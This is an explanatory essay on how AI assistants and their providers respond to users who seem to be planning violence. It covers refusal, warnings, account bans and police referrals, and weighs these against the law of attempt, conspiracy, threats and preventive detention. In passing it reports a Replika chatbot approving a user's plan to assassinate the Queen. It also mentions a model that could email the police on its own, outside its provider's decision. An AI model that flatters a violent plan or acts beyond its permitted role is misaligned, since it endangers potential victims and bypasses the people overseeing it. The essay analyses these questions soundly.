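# When an AI assistant should act on a user's predicted future wrongdoing

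## The choice an assistant faces when a user seems to be planning harm

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude talk with hundreds of millions of people, and a few of those people write about hurting someone. The assistant and the company that runs it (the provider) must then decide how to respond to a harm that has not happened and may never happen. They can refuse to help, try to talk the person out of it, close the account, contact someone close to the situation or go to the police. Their choice depends on inferred intent, a conclusion about what a user means to do, drawn from what he writes and does. Fiction, jokes and passing anger can look much like a plan in text. Therapists, teachers and police officers have long faced versions of this problem, but a provider faces it with strangers, in writing, and with so many conversations that software has to screen them first.

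### One conversation in three stages

Suppose a man talks to an assistant over a couple of weeks. At stage A he names a former partner and rages that she lied to him, wrecked his life and deserves whatever she gets. At stage B he asks where she works and what time she leaves. At stage C he says he has bought a gun and will go on Friday.

Many people write messages like stage A after a break-up and do nothing. Stage B is alarming because of the rage that came before it, since a courier or an old friend might ask the same thing. Stage C adds a weapon and a date, but the user still has not said what he will do on Friday, and he may not own the gun he says he has. The Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns and would kill his former girlfriend. His lawyer later said that he owned none, though the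 man pleaded guilty. Anyone who reads stage C as a planned killing has to be right that the user is telling the truth, that he intends the worst reading of his words, and that he will still intend it on Friday.

The assistant's choice therefore depends heavily on how well it connects one message with another. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to interpret an ambiguous request using the earlier context. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short notes about serious warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. If the man asked about her working hours in a new chat, ChatGPT could still take his earlier rage into account. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations, which is a good score, but a mistaken note could still carry over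 into someone's later chats.

### What the model can do and what only the provider can do

The possible responses run, roughly, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Response | In the example | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with care | At A, the model hears him out without feeding the anger | Model |
| Partial help | At B, it helps him write to her about returning his things but gives no workplace or hours | Model |
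| Full refusal | At B, it declines to help him reach her at all | Model |
| Warning | At C, it tells him that this looks like a plan to hurt her, urges him to hand the gun to someone else and points him to a crisis line | Model |
| Account ban | The provider closes his account | Provider |
| Alert | The provider contacts the former partner, or a friend he has named | Provider |
| Referral | The provider gives the police his words and his identity | Provider |

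Partial help is a mild form of refusal, which covers declining some or all of what a user asks for. OpenAI calls its version "safe completion": the model withholds the unsafe part of an answer and gives the rest where it safely can. Everything down to the warning happens inside the conversation, in seconds, with no human involved. A ban, an alert or a referral needs powers over the account or a line to the outside world, and an ordinary chat model has neither. (A model that can send email could in principle write to the police by itself, which is a different act from a provider's decision and raises problems of its own.)

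Some measures fall in between. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several chats end this way (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

The alert is the hardest response to rank, because its severity depends on who receives it. A note to a friend whom the user chose in advance may trouble him less than losing an account he needs for work. A message to the former partner is far more serious, because it may lead her to leave her home. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the milder kind of alert, for which an adult user names one trusted person. If automated systems detect a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify that person, and trained staff review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. The notification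 gives a general reason and no transcript. The feature covers only self-harm, so it would not warn the former partner in the example.

### Withholding help and acting against the user

If the assistant refuses to tell the man where his former partner works, it takes away nothing he had. He can look elsewhere, and nobody has accused him of anything. The developer can set a policy for everyone who sends those messages in that order, without forming a view about him in particular. Refusal is easy to defend if one sender in several hundred would use the address to hurt a former partner and the others would lose only a convenience.

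Referring a user to the police needs a different justification from refusing to help him. The provider takes words he wrote in one setting and gives them to people who can search his home and arrest him. If the provider is wrong about him, it cannot undo what he goes through in the following weeks. The natural justification is the defence of another person, which requires a real threat and a proportionate response, meaning one no harsher than the likelihood and gravity of the harm justify. A provider's wish to avoid taking part in harm is a good reason to refuse, but it doesn't support a referral, because refusing is enough to satisfy that wish.

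A woman applying for a court order against a violent former partner may need to know where he works, and her angry messages about him could look much like stages A and B. Refusing to help would harm her. Staying silent can also be wrong. A provider whose staff read stage C and did nothing has made a choice, and most people would say that someone who can probably prevent a killing with a phone call ought to call. If the model supplied the workplace at stage B, the provider helped create the danger and has a stronger reason than a bystander to step in at stage C.

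In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that a company should use a conversation only to produce replies, and they put the burden on the company to justify each other use. They acknowledge that this principle is a normative choice, not a norm they observed among users. Their reasons are that people confide in chatbots and that the company has far more knowledge and power than the user.

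### How a conversation reaches the police

The same study divides the route into conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. It applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Software first scans the text for risk instead of reading it to produce a reply, then a person reads it, then the state receives it, and finally a prosecutor may use it. Cheon and colleagues compare every stage with the original conversation, because a series of small changes can add up to a large departure from the setting in which the text was written.

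OpenAI has described the middle of this route in more detail than most companies. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists among the tools that scan content and behaviour. Trained staff then review a flagged case together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user, who may appeal, or send it for deeper investigation. OpenAI reserves these investigations for a limited subset of cases, and staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. The company notifies law enforcement when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) gave a shorter account of the same route and added that the company was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement.

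Once the police have the text, the provider loses control of it. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) relates that in the Florida case, OpenAI reported to the FBI, which passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared the chat logs with text messages the man had sent his former girlfriend, and the comparison became the basis for his arrest. By then the purpose had shifted from preventing a killing to punishing a crime. Cheon and colleagues argue that this shift needs its own justification. They point out that some threat statutes presuppose a threat that another person received or could have seen, and it is unsettled whether words typed only to an AI qualify.

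Referring a user to law enforcement differs from answering a government request because the suspicion begins with the company rather than with an official. Under its policy on government requests for user data, OpenAI (2026) hands over data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, governments made 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the following three months, the company contacted law enforcement without being asked more than 200 times.

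### Degrees of certainty

Courts generally require the state to be more certain before it takes more serious action against someone. Under reasonable suspicion, the lowest of the familiar American standards, a police officer may briefly stop a person based on specific facts, but not on a hunch alone (*Terry v. Ohio*, 1968). Police need probable cause to make an arrest or obtain a search warrant. For searches, the Supreme Court described this in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a fair probability of finding evidence. The Court has declined to define probable cause as a percentage, and the standard can be met by something less than "more likely than not".

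In most civil lawsuits, a party must show that its claim is more likely true than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities or, in America, the preponderance of the evidence. Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard, which requires a claim to be highly probable. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required at least that much before a state could commit someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely and against their will. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts avoid putting a number on that standard, but people who do often say 90 per cent or more.

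A provider deciding on a referral works with looser phrases. A "good-faith belief" is one that the person disclosing honestly holds, even if the evidence is thin and the belief is wrong. The term is common in disclosure law, including the emergency provisions of the US Stored Communications Act. "Reasonable grounds to suspect", a phrase from British and Canadian law that often governs duties to report suspected money laundering, is stricter in one way, because there must be facts that would make a reasonable person suspicious. It still requires only a possibility, so it belongs near reasonable suspicion. OpenAI's "imminent and credible" doesn't fit on this scale, because it combines how soon the harm might happen with how believable the threat is. As Cheon and colleagues note, it also leaves open which facts decide a case.

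At stage A, an officer who read the man's messages would have little more than a hunch. By stage C, the officer would very likely have reasonable suspicion. Probable cause would be harder to establish, since buying a gun is often lawful and the man has not said what Friday is for. A provider could still refer him at stage C in good faith. This lower standard is defensible because a referral is only a tip, which anyone may give, and the police must still meet their own standards before they arrest anybody. That defence is weaker in this example because the police would arrive at the door of a man they believe to be armed and about to kill, and much could go wrong before anyone weighs the evidence.

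### The two kinds of error

A false positive is a person flagged as dangerous who would not have done the act, and a false negative is a person who does it after software or reviewers let him pass. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A provider that referred everyone at stage A would reach more attackers, but it would also refer many heartbroken people who would not have done it. It could refer fewer of them by always waiting for stage C, but it would then miss the man who types nothing between his first outburst and Friday.

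The harm a false positive does depends on the response. If the model wrongly refuses, the user is annoyed. A referral to law enforcement can lead to detention. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days and released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. He may have been dangerous, but if he was not, the harm from the mistake includes those 54 days in detention.

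After the police step in, outsiders can seldom tell whether the person would have attacked anyone, because nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened. The person's own explanation settles little. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) relays press reports of two people whom Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported to the police over threats of gun violence. One said he had been joking and the other said she used Claude as a diary, but a guilty person might give the same explanations as an innocent one. Mistaken reports are therefore hard to identify, whereas a failure to report someone who then attacks has victims and makes the news. This imbalance pushes providers towards lower thresholds for reporting, whether or not lower thresholds do more good than harm.

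### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In February 2026 a person whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned the previous June, without telling the police, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had since made its referral criteria more flexible and would now refer such an account even if the user never specified target, means and timing. By then, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The 200-odd referrals of the third quarter come to about one for every four million weekly users. OpenAI credits them with disrupting violent plots, but Rijo notes that it has not published how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. A Canadian bill of June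 2026 would require chatbot services to be open about when they report users in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. A new commission would also issue guidelines on when services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

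## When criminal law treats an unfinished crime as a crime

Most criminal offences punish a harm that someone has caused. Inchoate offences, mainly attempt, conspiracy and solicitation, are complete before the intended harm happens. Judges have spent more than two centuries working out how far a plan must go before the state may punish it. Their rules suggest possible thresholds for acting when a user seems to be planning violence, but they give limited help with the timing of a referral, because attempt law requires conduct that a provider usually cannot see, and several of the other rules assume that the user was talking to a person.

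### Attempt

To convict someone of attempt, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended the full crime and did something towards it. In England, a person can commit murder while intending only serious injury, but attempted murder requires an intent to kill. The man in the example expresses no such intent at stage A, when he writes that his former partner deserves whatever she gets, and even at stage C a jury would have to infer it.

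Legal systems differ mainly over how much he has to do. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have borrowed from, requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime (section 5.01). The step must strongly corroborate the person's purpose, so the conduct itself has to support the conclusion that he meant to go through with it. The Code lists examples that can be enough:

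- lying in wait for the intended victim, searching for her or following her
- luring her to the place where the crime is to happen
- scouting that place
- unlawfully entering a building or vehicle where the crime is to happen
- possessing materials made specially for the crime, or materials that serve no lawful purpose in the circumstances
- getting an innocent person to carry out part of the crime

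English law requires the defendant to have gone further. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, he must have done an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Gullefer* (1990), a man had bet £18 on a greyhound that was losing. He climbed onto the track and waved his arms at the dogs, hoping the stewards would void the race so he could get his stake back. A jury convicted him of attempted theft, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because he still had to ask the bookmaker for the money. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man about a yard from the door of a post office. He had an imitation gun and a threatening note, and he admitted he had planned a robbery. The court quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not entered the building.

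*R v Jones* (1990) is closer to the example. The defendant, whose lover had left him for another man, got into that man's car and pointed a loaded shotgun at him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction for attempted murder, but it treated buying the gun, shortening it, loading it and travelling to the scene as only preparation.

Neither American nor English law would treat stage A as an attempt. Stage B comes closer under American law, because asking where she works could count as searching for the victim. But a jury would have to be sure that the man already meant to kill her, and his question has too many other explanations. At stage C, an American prosecutor would have an arguable case if the man had in fact bought the gun and found out her hours, but an English prosecutor would not. Under the reasoning in *Jones*, the man could drive to her workplace with the gun loaded and still only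 be preparing the crime.

The words "really had" matter because a chat log contains only the user's own account of what he has done. The police can often check whether the gun exists, which is one of the better arguments for telling them.

### Why the law waits for conduct

Nobody can observe an intention directly, so a state that punished intention alone would have to rely on confessions, diaries and guesswork. It would often be wrong, because far more people imagine violence than commit it. Requiring more than intention also gives people a chance to change their minds, which lawyers call *locus poenitentiae*, or room for repentance. If planning a killing were already the full crime, someone halfway through a plan would have less to gain by stopping.

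Under the Model Penal Code, criminal liability begins early, once a person has taken a substantial step toward the crime, but the Code offsets this with a renunciation defence. He escapes conviction if he abandons the crime completely and voluntarily. Abandonment is not voluntary if he stops because detection has become more likely or the crime harder, and it is not complete if he is only waiting for a better moment or choosing another victim.

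The model's warning can affect whether the man has this defence. If the model persuades him to stop at stage C by getting him to think about what he would be doing to his former partner and to himself, his change of mind looks voluntary. If he stops because the model tells him that staff may read the chat and call the police, the defence probably fails, though she is just as safe. The model should use whichever warning is more likely to stop him.

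English law has no renunciation defence, so only the late line between preparation and attempt gives people time to change their minds. Campbell told the police that he had changed his mind before they stopped him, which may have been true. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, thought the courts had let some dangerous people off too easily and in 2007 proposed a separate offence of criminal preparation. It dropped the proposal two years later.

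### Conspiracy and the need for a second person

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. The agreement is itself the offence, so people can be punished much earlier than they could be for an attempt. English law requires nothing more, but many American statutes also require an overt act, meaning any step by one member to carry out the plan, which can be as small as a phone call. The usual justification is that two people who have agreed to commit a crime are more dangerous than one person thinking about it, because they can divide the work and each makes it harder for the other to back out.

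American jurisdictions disagree about whether a conspiracy requires at least two people who intend the crime. Federal courts follow a bilateral rule, which requires this, so a man who agrees to commit a murder with an undercover officer is not guilty of conspiracy, because the officer never intended the killing. The Model Penal Code and many states follow a unilateral rule, which considers only the defendant's intent, so the same man would be guilty.

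A prosecution over the Tumbler Ridge attack shows what investigators look for in a human partner. On 6 October 2026, US authorities arrested James Cody Bryant of Bellingham, Washington, who also goes by Melody Bryant, on a charge of conspiring to murder people in a foreign country. Authorities allege that she communicated with the attacker for six months, advised her on firearms and on hiding her messages, and sent money for a lighter to be used in an explosive device, according to ABC News' *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (2026). The Canadian Press' *U.S. man charged for conspiring with Tumbler Ridge killer* (2026) reports a further allegation that she told the attacker how to start her car on the way to the school. The two exchanged messages on the chat platform Discord, according to KIRO 7's *Bellingham man charged with conspiring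 to commit murder* (2026).

A grand jury indicted Bryant on 14 October, and she pleaded not guilty eight days later. The indictment means only that there is probable cause to pursue the case, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026) explains. According to WDBO's *Washington resident charged with conspiracy in Canada school shooting pleads not guilty* (2026), her lawyer has stressed that she sometimes tried to talk the attacker out of the attack, and investigators accept this.

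Officials have made much of her silence. The acting US attorney said that she may have been able to prevent the shooting but "chose not to", as quoted by Ali, in *Bellingham resident charged, accused of offering help to B.C. Tumbler Ridge shooter*. Keeping quiet about someone else's plan does not make a person a conspirator, however. Prosecutors need an agreement, and the money and the advice are their evidence of one. Her attempts at dissuasion cut the other way, at least for the days on which she made them. (Under the Model Penal Code, a conspirator who has second thoughts escapes liability only by thwarting the plan, so half-hearted discouragement followed by more help would not be enough.)

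If the attacker had discussed the plan only with an assistant, and the assistant had given the same advice, prosecutors could not have charged the two with conspiracy. The bilateral rule requires a second guilty mind, and the law does not attribute one to a model. Under the unilateral rule, the other party need not mean what they say, but the Code still requires an agreement with another person, and a model isn't a person in law. A charge of solicitation, the crime of asking or encouraging another person to commit an offence, would fail for the same reason.

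Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he meant to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied approvingly. He went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021 and later pleaded guilty to making threats to kill, possessing an offensive weapon and an offence under the Treason Act. His own actions were enough to support these charges, so prosecutors did not need to prove that he had conspired with the chatbot.

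Part of the reasoning behind conspiracy law still applies to such conversations. A model that flatters a user's plan could strengthen his resolve as a friend might, which is a reason to train models not to do so. But unlike a co-conspirator, the model won't carry out the crime without him or reproach him for backing out. If the model can act on his behalf, however, and he has it send messages to lure his former partner somewhere, a court would probably treat the model as his tool and the messages as his own conduct. Luring a victim is on the Code's list of substantial steps.

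### *United States v. Valle*

The evidence in the leading case on telling a real agreement from a fantasy looked a lot like an AI chat log, though no AI was involved. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, spent his nights on a fetish website discussing with strangers how he would kidnap, torture, cook and eat women he knew. He shared photographs of the women, who included his wife. She found the messages in 2012 and went to the FBI. Prosecutors charged Valle with conspiracy to kidnap, and a jury convicted him in March 2013.

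Valle had discussed kidnapping women with 24 people. The prosecution accepted that he was role-playing with 21 of them but argued that he had made real agreements with the other three. Judge Paul Gardephe compared the two sets of messages, found no reliable difference and acquitted him of the conspiracy in 2014. In both sets, Valle boasted of equipment he didn't own, such as a soundproofed basement. He gave false details about the women and withheld facts that a real accomplice would have needed to find them. Dates for the kidnappings passed without Valle or the people he was messaging mentioning it. He never met any of the three or spoke to them by phone.

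The prosecution's better evidence came from outside the chats. Valle had searched online for how to make chloroform and had looked up a woman in a police database. He had travelled to Maryland with his wife and baby and shared a meal with another woman around the time he was discussing her abduction. A federal appeals court upheld the acquittal by two votes to one in December 2015. The majority thought that a man who used real women in his fantasies might do all of this without meaning to kidnap anybody. Judge Chester Straub dissented, arguing that the jury had weighed the same evidence and was entitled to believe that Valle was serious.

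One of the three men, Michael Van Hise, did go to prison for a separate kidnapping plot. A co-defendant in that plot had bought a stun gun and met undercover agents in person.

Stage C is frightening because it involves a real woman, a date and a claim to have the means, but Valle's messages had all three. Specific detail is therefore weaker evidence of a real plan than it seems, and a reviewer at an AI company would have less to go on than the judges and jurors who disagreed about Valle after a full trial. His wife may still have been right to report him, since she had good reason to be frightened and the outcome of the trial doesn't settle whether her report was sensible when she made it. But if the appeal court was right, the report did Valle serious harm, because he spent about 20 months in custody.

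### Offences of preparation

Legislatures have sometimes decided that waiting for an attempt is too risky. Section 5 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to do anything to prepare for an act of terrorism, intending to commit one or help someone else commit one. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The prosecution does not have to show that the defendant had settled on a particular attack, and the conduct can be as ordinary as buying a train ticket, so a conviction depends largely on proving the intention. A conversation with an AI assistant could be the main evidence of that intention.

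Section 5 doesn't cover the man in the example. British law defines terrorism by its aims, which include advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and he wants to hurt one woman for private reasons. In 2025 Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the government, recommended a similar offence of preparing to kill two or more people, whatever the motive. That wouldn't cover him either. If Parliament created an equivalent offence for one intended victim, stage C would probably qualify, provided that he had bought the gun and a jury was sure what he meant to do with it. Stage B might also qualify, because looking up her working hours is conduct in preparation if he already intends to kill her. The case would then depend entirely on inferring his intent from his messages, and *Valle* shows how hard that is.

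### Threats, and whether a chatbot can receive one

A threat is a finished crime, but it consists of words about future violence, so it is the offence that most resembles what a user does in a chat. The US Constitution does not protect "true threats", which are serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence, as opposed to jokes or exaggeration. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages, some of which suggested that he was watching her or wished her dead. The Supreme Court held that the state must prove the sender was at least reckless, meaning that he knew there was a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway. The state does not have to prove that he intended to carry out the threat.

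Under a ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, prosecutors do not have to prove that the threatened violence was imminent, although imminence can help show that a statement is a true threat. OpenAI's reporting standard, which requires an "imminent and credible" risk, is stricter than threat law on this point.

Cheon and colleagues called it unsettled whether words typed only to an AI are a threat, and a Florida prosecution now raises that question. Florida's statute, *Written or electronic threats to kill, do bodily injury* (Florida Senate, 2024), makes it a felony to send, post or transmit a written threat "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". According to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026), prosecutors have charged the woman who called Claude her diary with violating this statute by telling the chatbot that she would attack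 a sheriff's office.

The argument for the prosecution is that somebody could view her words and somebody did. *She used Claude as a diary*, by a developer writing as slabb (2026), argues that the company's human review supplied the "another person" the statute needs. A broad reading of the statute also has some support from Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal in *N.H., A CHILD vs STATE OF FLORIDA* (2023). A teacher saw a sheet of paper on a schoolgirl's desk with the word "Kill" above the names of two teachers. The majority held that the girl could be said to have "posted" it by leaving it in plain view, and that how a threat becomes public does not matter. But the court was deciding only whether there was probable cause to detain the girl, and it left her intent for trial.

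The arguments against are stronger. Judge Maciver, dissenting in the schoolgirl's case, wrote that Florida has not made bad thoughts a crime even when someone writes them down, and that a threat requires an act of communication. The prosecutor had conceded something similar by acknowledging that the charge did not include the girl's journal at home, which contained a far more detailed plan to kill people, with weapons and times. In an earlier Florida case, *O'Leary v. State*, the court held that a man had "sent" a threat by posting it where his Facebook friends could see it. The court contrasted this with a private journal or any other medium that other people cannot access, Insurance Journal (2013) reported.

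A chat with an assistant falls between the two, because it feels private to the user but the provider's staff can open it. If staff access is enough to make a chat a threat, a note in online storage might be one too. That reading would also weaken the case that the statute is constitutional. When a Florida appeal court upheld the statute, it quoted an earlier decision that the statute's limited purpose is to punish threats people send, for example through social media. The ruling is reproduced in the *Grigoriou Appendix*, part of a 2026 filing at the US Supreme Court.

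The user's state of mind is another obstacle. A legal bulletin from the Florida Department of Law Enforcement notes that *Counterman* and a Florida decision of the same year, *T.R.W. v. State*, both address criminal intent at trial. Someone who sincerely believes that only software will process her words has not knowingly risked frightening anyone. The more plainly a company tells users that staff may read and report their chats, which is otherwise good practice, the easier it is for a prosecutor to argue that a user knew she had an audience.

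English law is clearer because section 16 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861 requires a threat to kill to be made to another person, with the intention that this person will fear it will be carried out. A user who writes only to a model does not intend to frighten another person, and so does not meet this requirement.

Stages A and B contain no threat on any of these views, since the man has described his anger and asked a question. His words at stage C could well be a threat if he sent them to his former partner, but they are better treated as evidence of what he intends when he types them to an assistant. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes a threats prosecution in which the defendant said he had been speaking as a video game character. The government responded partly by using words that a hidden program had recorded him typing on his own computer as proof that he was contemplating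 violence. Prosecutors can often use chats in this way and base the charge on something else. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) describes a stalking case against the Florida man whose texts detectives compared with his ChatGPT logs.

### Liability for helping

The rules so far concern what the user has done. The law on when a supplier becomes responsible for a customer's crime is more directly relevant to refusal.

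In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the owner of a telephone answering service in California knew that some of his customers were sex workers who used it to take calls from clients. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to commit prostitution. The appeal court upheld the dismissal of the case, holding that a supplier can know a customer's purpose without sharing it. A jury may infer that he shares it if he has a stake in the crime (for instance, because he charges criminals inflated prices), if his product has no legitimate use, or if the customer buys far more than any lawful business would need. The court added that knowledge alone might be enough to convict a supplier when the crime is serious, and that his duty to dissociate himself from a customer's plans is much stronger when they involve a felony.

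*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) points towards less liability. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group used their services and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated the group like any other user. The Court also held that they had no general duty to remove customers who might be using their services for wrongdoing.

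An AI company can rely on *Taamneh* when it merely keeps an account open, but the argument is weaker when the assistant has answered a particular request. Twitter carried messages that other people had written, whereas an assistant writes its own reply to one user and can see his earlier messages. If he has said that he wants to hurt a woman and the assistant then works out when she leaves the office, it has given him specific help.

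In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's exchanges with the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) quotes him as saying that his prosecutors would charge a person with murder for giving the same answers. According to Tampa Free Press' *Could A Chatbot Face Murder Charges?*, the theory is that Florida punishes anyone who aids, counsels or abets a crime as if they had committed it. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged harm.

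Uthmeier's comparison leaves out intent. A person who answers a stranger's factual questions is not a murderer unless he means to help with a killing, and it is hard to say whose intent would count when software wrote the answers. OpenAI's reply is also incomplete, because information can help a killer even if he could have found it elsewhere, although its wide availability does suggest that most people who ask have lawful reasons. What OpenAI knew may matter more. The Florida Attorney General's Office lists subpoenas for the company's internal policies and training materials on user threats in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

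New York's offence of criminal facilitation goes further than *Lauria*. A person commits it if he believes he is probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, and he provides the means or opportunity for a felony that the other person then commits. The helper need not want the crime to happen.

These rules support an assistant in refusing before the user has done enough to be convicted of attempt. At stage B the man has not committed an attempt under English law, and probably not under American law. But a human clerk who had heard his rage and then told him when the woman works would already be taking a risk, which the clerk could avoid by declining. *Lauria* did not require the owner to investigate his customers or report them to the police. The clerk may also decline on a suspicion too weak to make him liable for helping, because a customer generally has no right to his assistance.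 At stage A the assistant has nothing to withhold, because the man has not asked for anything that would help him hurt the woman.

### Punishment after a trial and action before it

Courts use all these doctrines to decide whether they may punish someone. The prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, the defendant can answer it, and the jury sees evidence from outside the conversation. A provider reading a transcript has none of this, and it is deciding whether to refer a user, not whether to punish him. It should sometimes refer him before he has committed an attempt, because on the English test waiting for one could mean waiting until he was pointing the gun.

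English law lets the police arrest someone they reasonably suspect is about to commit an offence. Campbell's conviction was quashed, but if he was going to rob the post office, the officers who stopped him outside still prevented the robbery.

A referral can do serious harm before a court sorts things out. The schoolgirl in Florida was confined to her home before any court had decided whether she meant to threaten anyone, and Valle had already spent 20 months in custody when the appeal court ruled on his case.

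## When the state may restrain someone for what they might do

At stage C the man in the example has probably not attempted murder under English law, but few people would want the police to ignore him until he does. Preventive justice is the body of theory on when the state may coerce people to prevent harm, rather than to punish harm already done. Its hardest subject is preventive detention, which means locking someone up because of what officials expect them to do. The federal government and all 50 states in the US have statutes that permit it, so Klein and Wittes (2011) call many Americans' belief that their law forbids it a civic myth. Governments use such powers to hold some defendants before trial and some people with severe mental illness or contagious diseases.

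An AI provider cannot detain anyone, but its referral can lead to someone's detention. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for far longer about what justifies detaining people than about what justifies reporting a chat.

### The duty to prevent harm

*Preventive Justice* (2014), which the Oxford lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner wrote after a three-year study, is one of the fullest accounts of when the state may restrain someone for what they might do. According to the University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project* page, scholars had written at length about when the state may punish people but much less about when it may coerce them to prevent crime. Ashworth and Zedner examine powers as different as stop and search, detention before trial and quarantine, and ask what should limit them.

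The book *Preventive Justice* accepts that the state has a duty to protect people from harm. The state must also treat the person it suspects justly, which means respecting his rights. According to Carvalho's *Review of Preventive Justice* (2015), the book raises the concern that governments usually sacrifice the suspect's rights when these duties conflict. A power to lock up dangerous people protects the public from them, but it also leaves everyone less secure against the state.

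Ashworth and Zedner therefore propose that the state should coerce someone only when this is necessary to prevent serious harm, and that it should use the least restrictive measure that would work. The state should have to prove that the person is dangerous, and the person should have a fair chance to dispute the evidence. The measure should be reviewed regularly and ended once the danger has passed. They set stricter limits on detention, because they hold that everyone has a right to be presumed harmless and that a person loses it only in exceptional circumstances, chiefly by committing a serious violent crime.

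Britain's antisocial behaviour orders show why proof matters so much when the state restrains someone for what they might do. From 1999 a court could forbid a person to do something otherwise lawful, such as entering a particular street, and the person could go to prison for up to five years for disobeying. Because the order was officially civil, the authorities could try to obtain one without meeting the criminal standard of proof. In 2002 the House of Lords ruled that magistrates must apply that standard when deciding whether the person had behaved antisocially.

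Carvalho's main criticism is that the book applies limits devised for punishment to prevention without asking whether the system of punishment is itself sound. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it does little to weaken the principles, because detention should require evidence and review whatever officials call it.

### The freedom to choose otherwise

The man could be furious on Monday, set off for her office on Friday and turn back halfway. The philosopher Antony Duff argues that the state should leave responsible adults free to decide how to act, including whether to obey the law, and may coerce them only once they have begun a crime. If the police lock the man up on Monday because they predict a shooting, they treat him as a hazard to manage rather than as someone who can listen to reasons. Zedner's *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* similarly argues that acting against people before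 they do wrong denies them the chance to stay innocent by choosing to do right.

One reply is that predicting a choice doesn't deny anyone's ability to make it. A shopkeeper who watches a known thief expects him to steal but still believes he could choose not to. States also quarantine people with dangerous infections, who are as capable of choosing as anyone else. Quarantine is an imperfect comparison, because an infected person can spread a disease whatever he decides, whereas the man can decide to stay at home. But his former partner bears the risk while he makes up his mind. Duff's argument is much easier to accept at stage A than when the man has a gun and has chosen a date.

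The law professor Kimberly Kessler Ferzan tries to answer Duff's objection while still protecting the victim. American law punishes responsible adults who have committed crimes and confines some people whose mental illness makes them dangerous. In *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, Ferzan (2011) pointed out that neither practice covers a sane adult who is working towards a crime he hasn't yet committed. She argues that the state may restrain him for the same reason that a victim may fight back.

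If a man points a gun at a woman and says he is going to kill her, he cannot complain when she defends herself, even though he might have missed or lost his nerve. By choosing to threaten her, he has given up his right not to be stopped. Ferzan contrasts him with a man who has been pushed down a well and will crush the person at the bottom. The falling man has chosen nothing, so if the person below may kill him, it cannot be because he has given up a right. Someone who merely fits a prediction of violence is similar to the falling man, but someone who has begun to act on an intention to commit a crime is more like the gunman.

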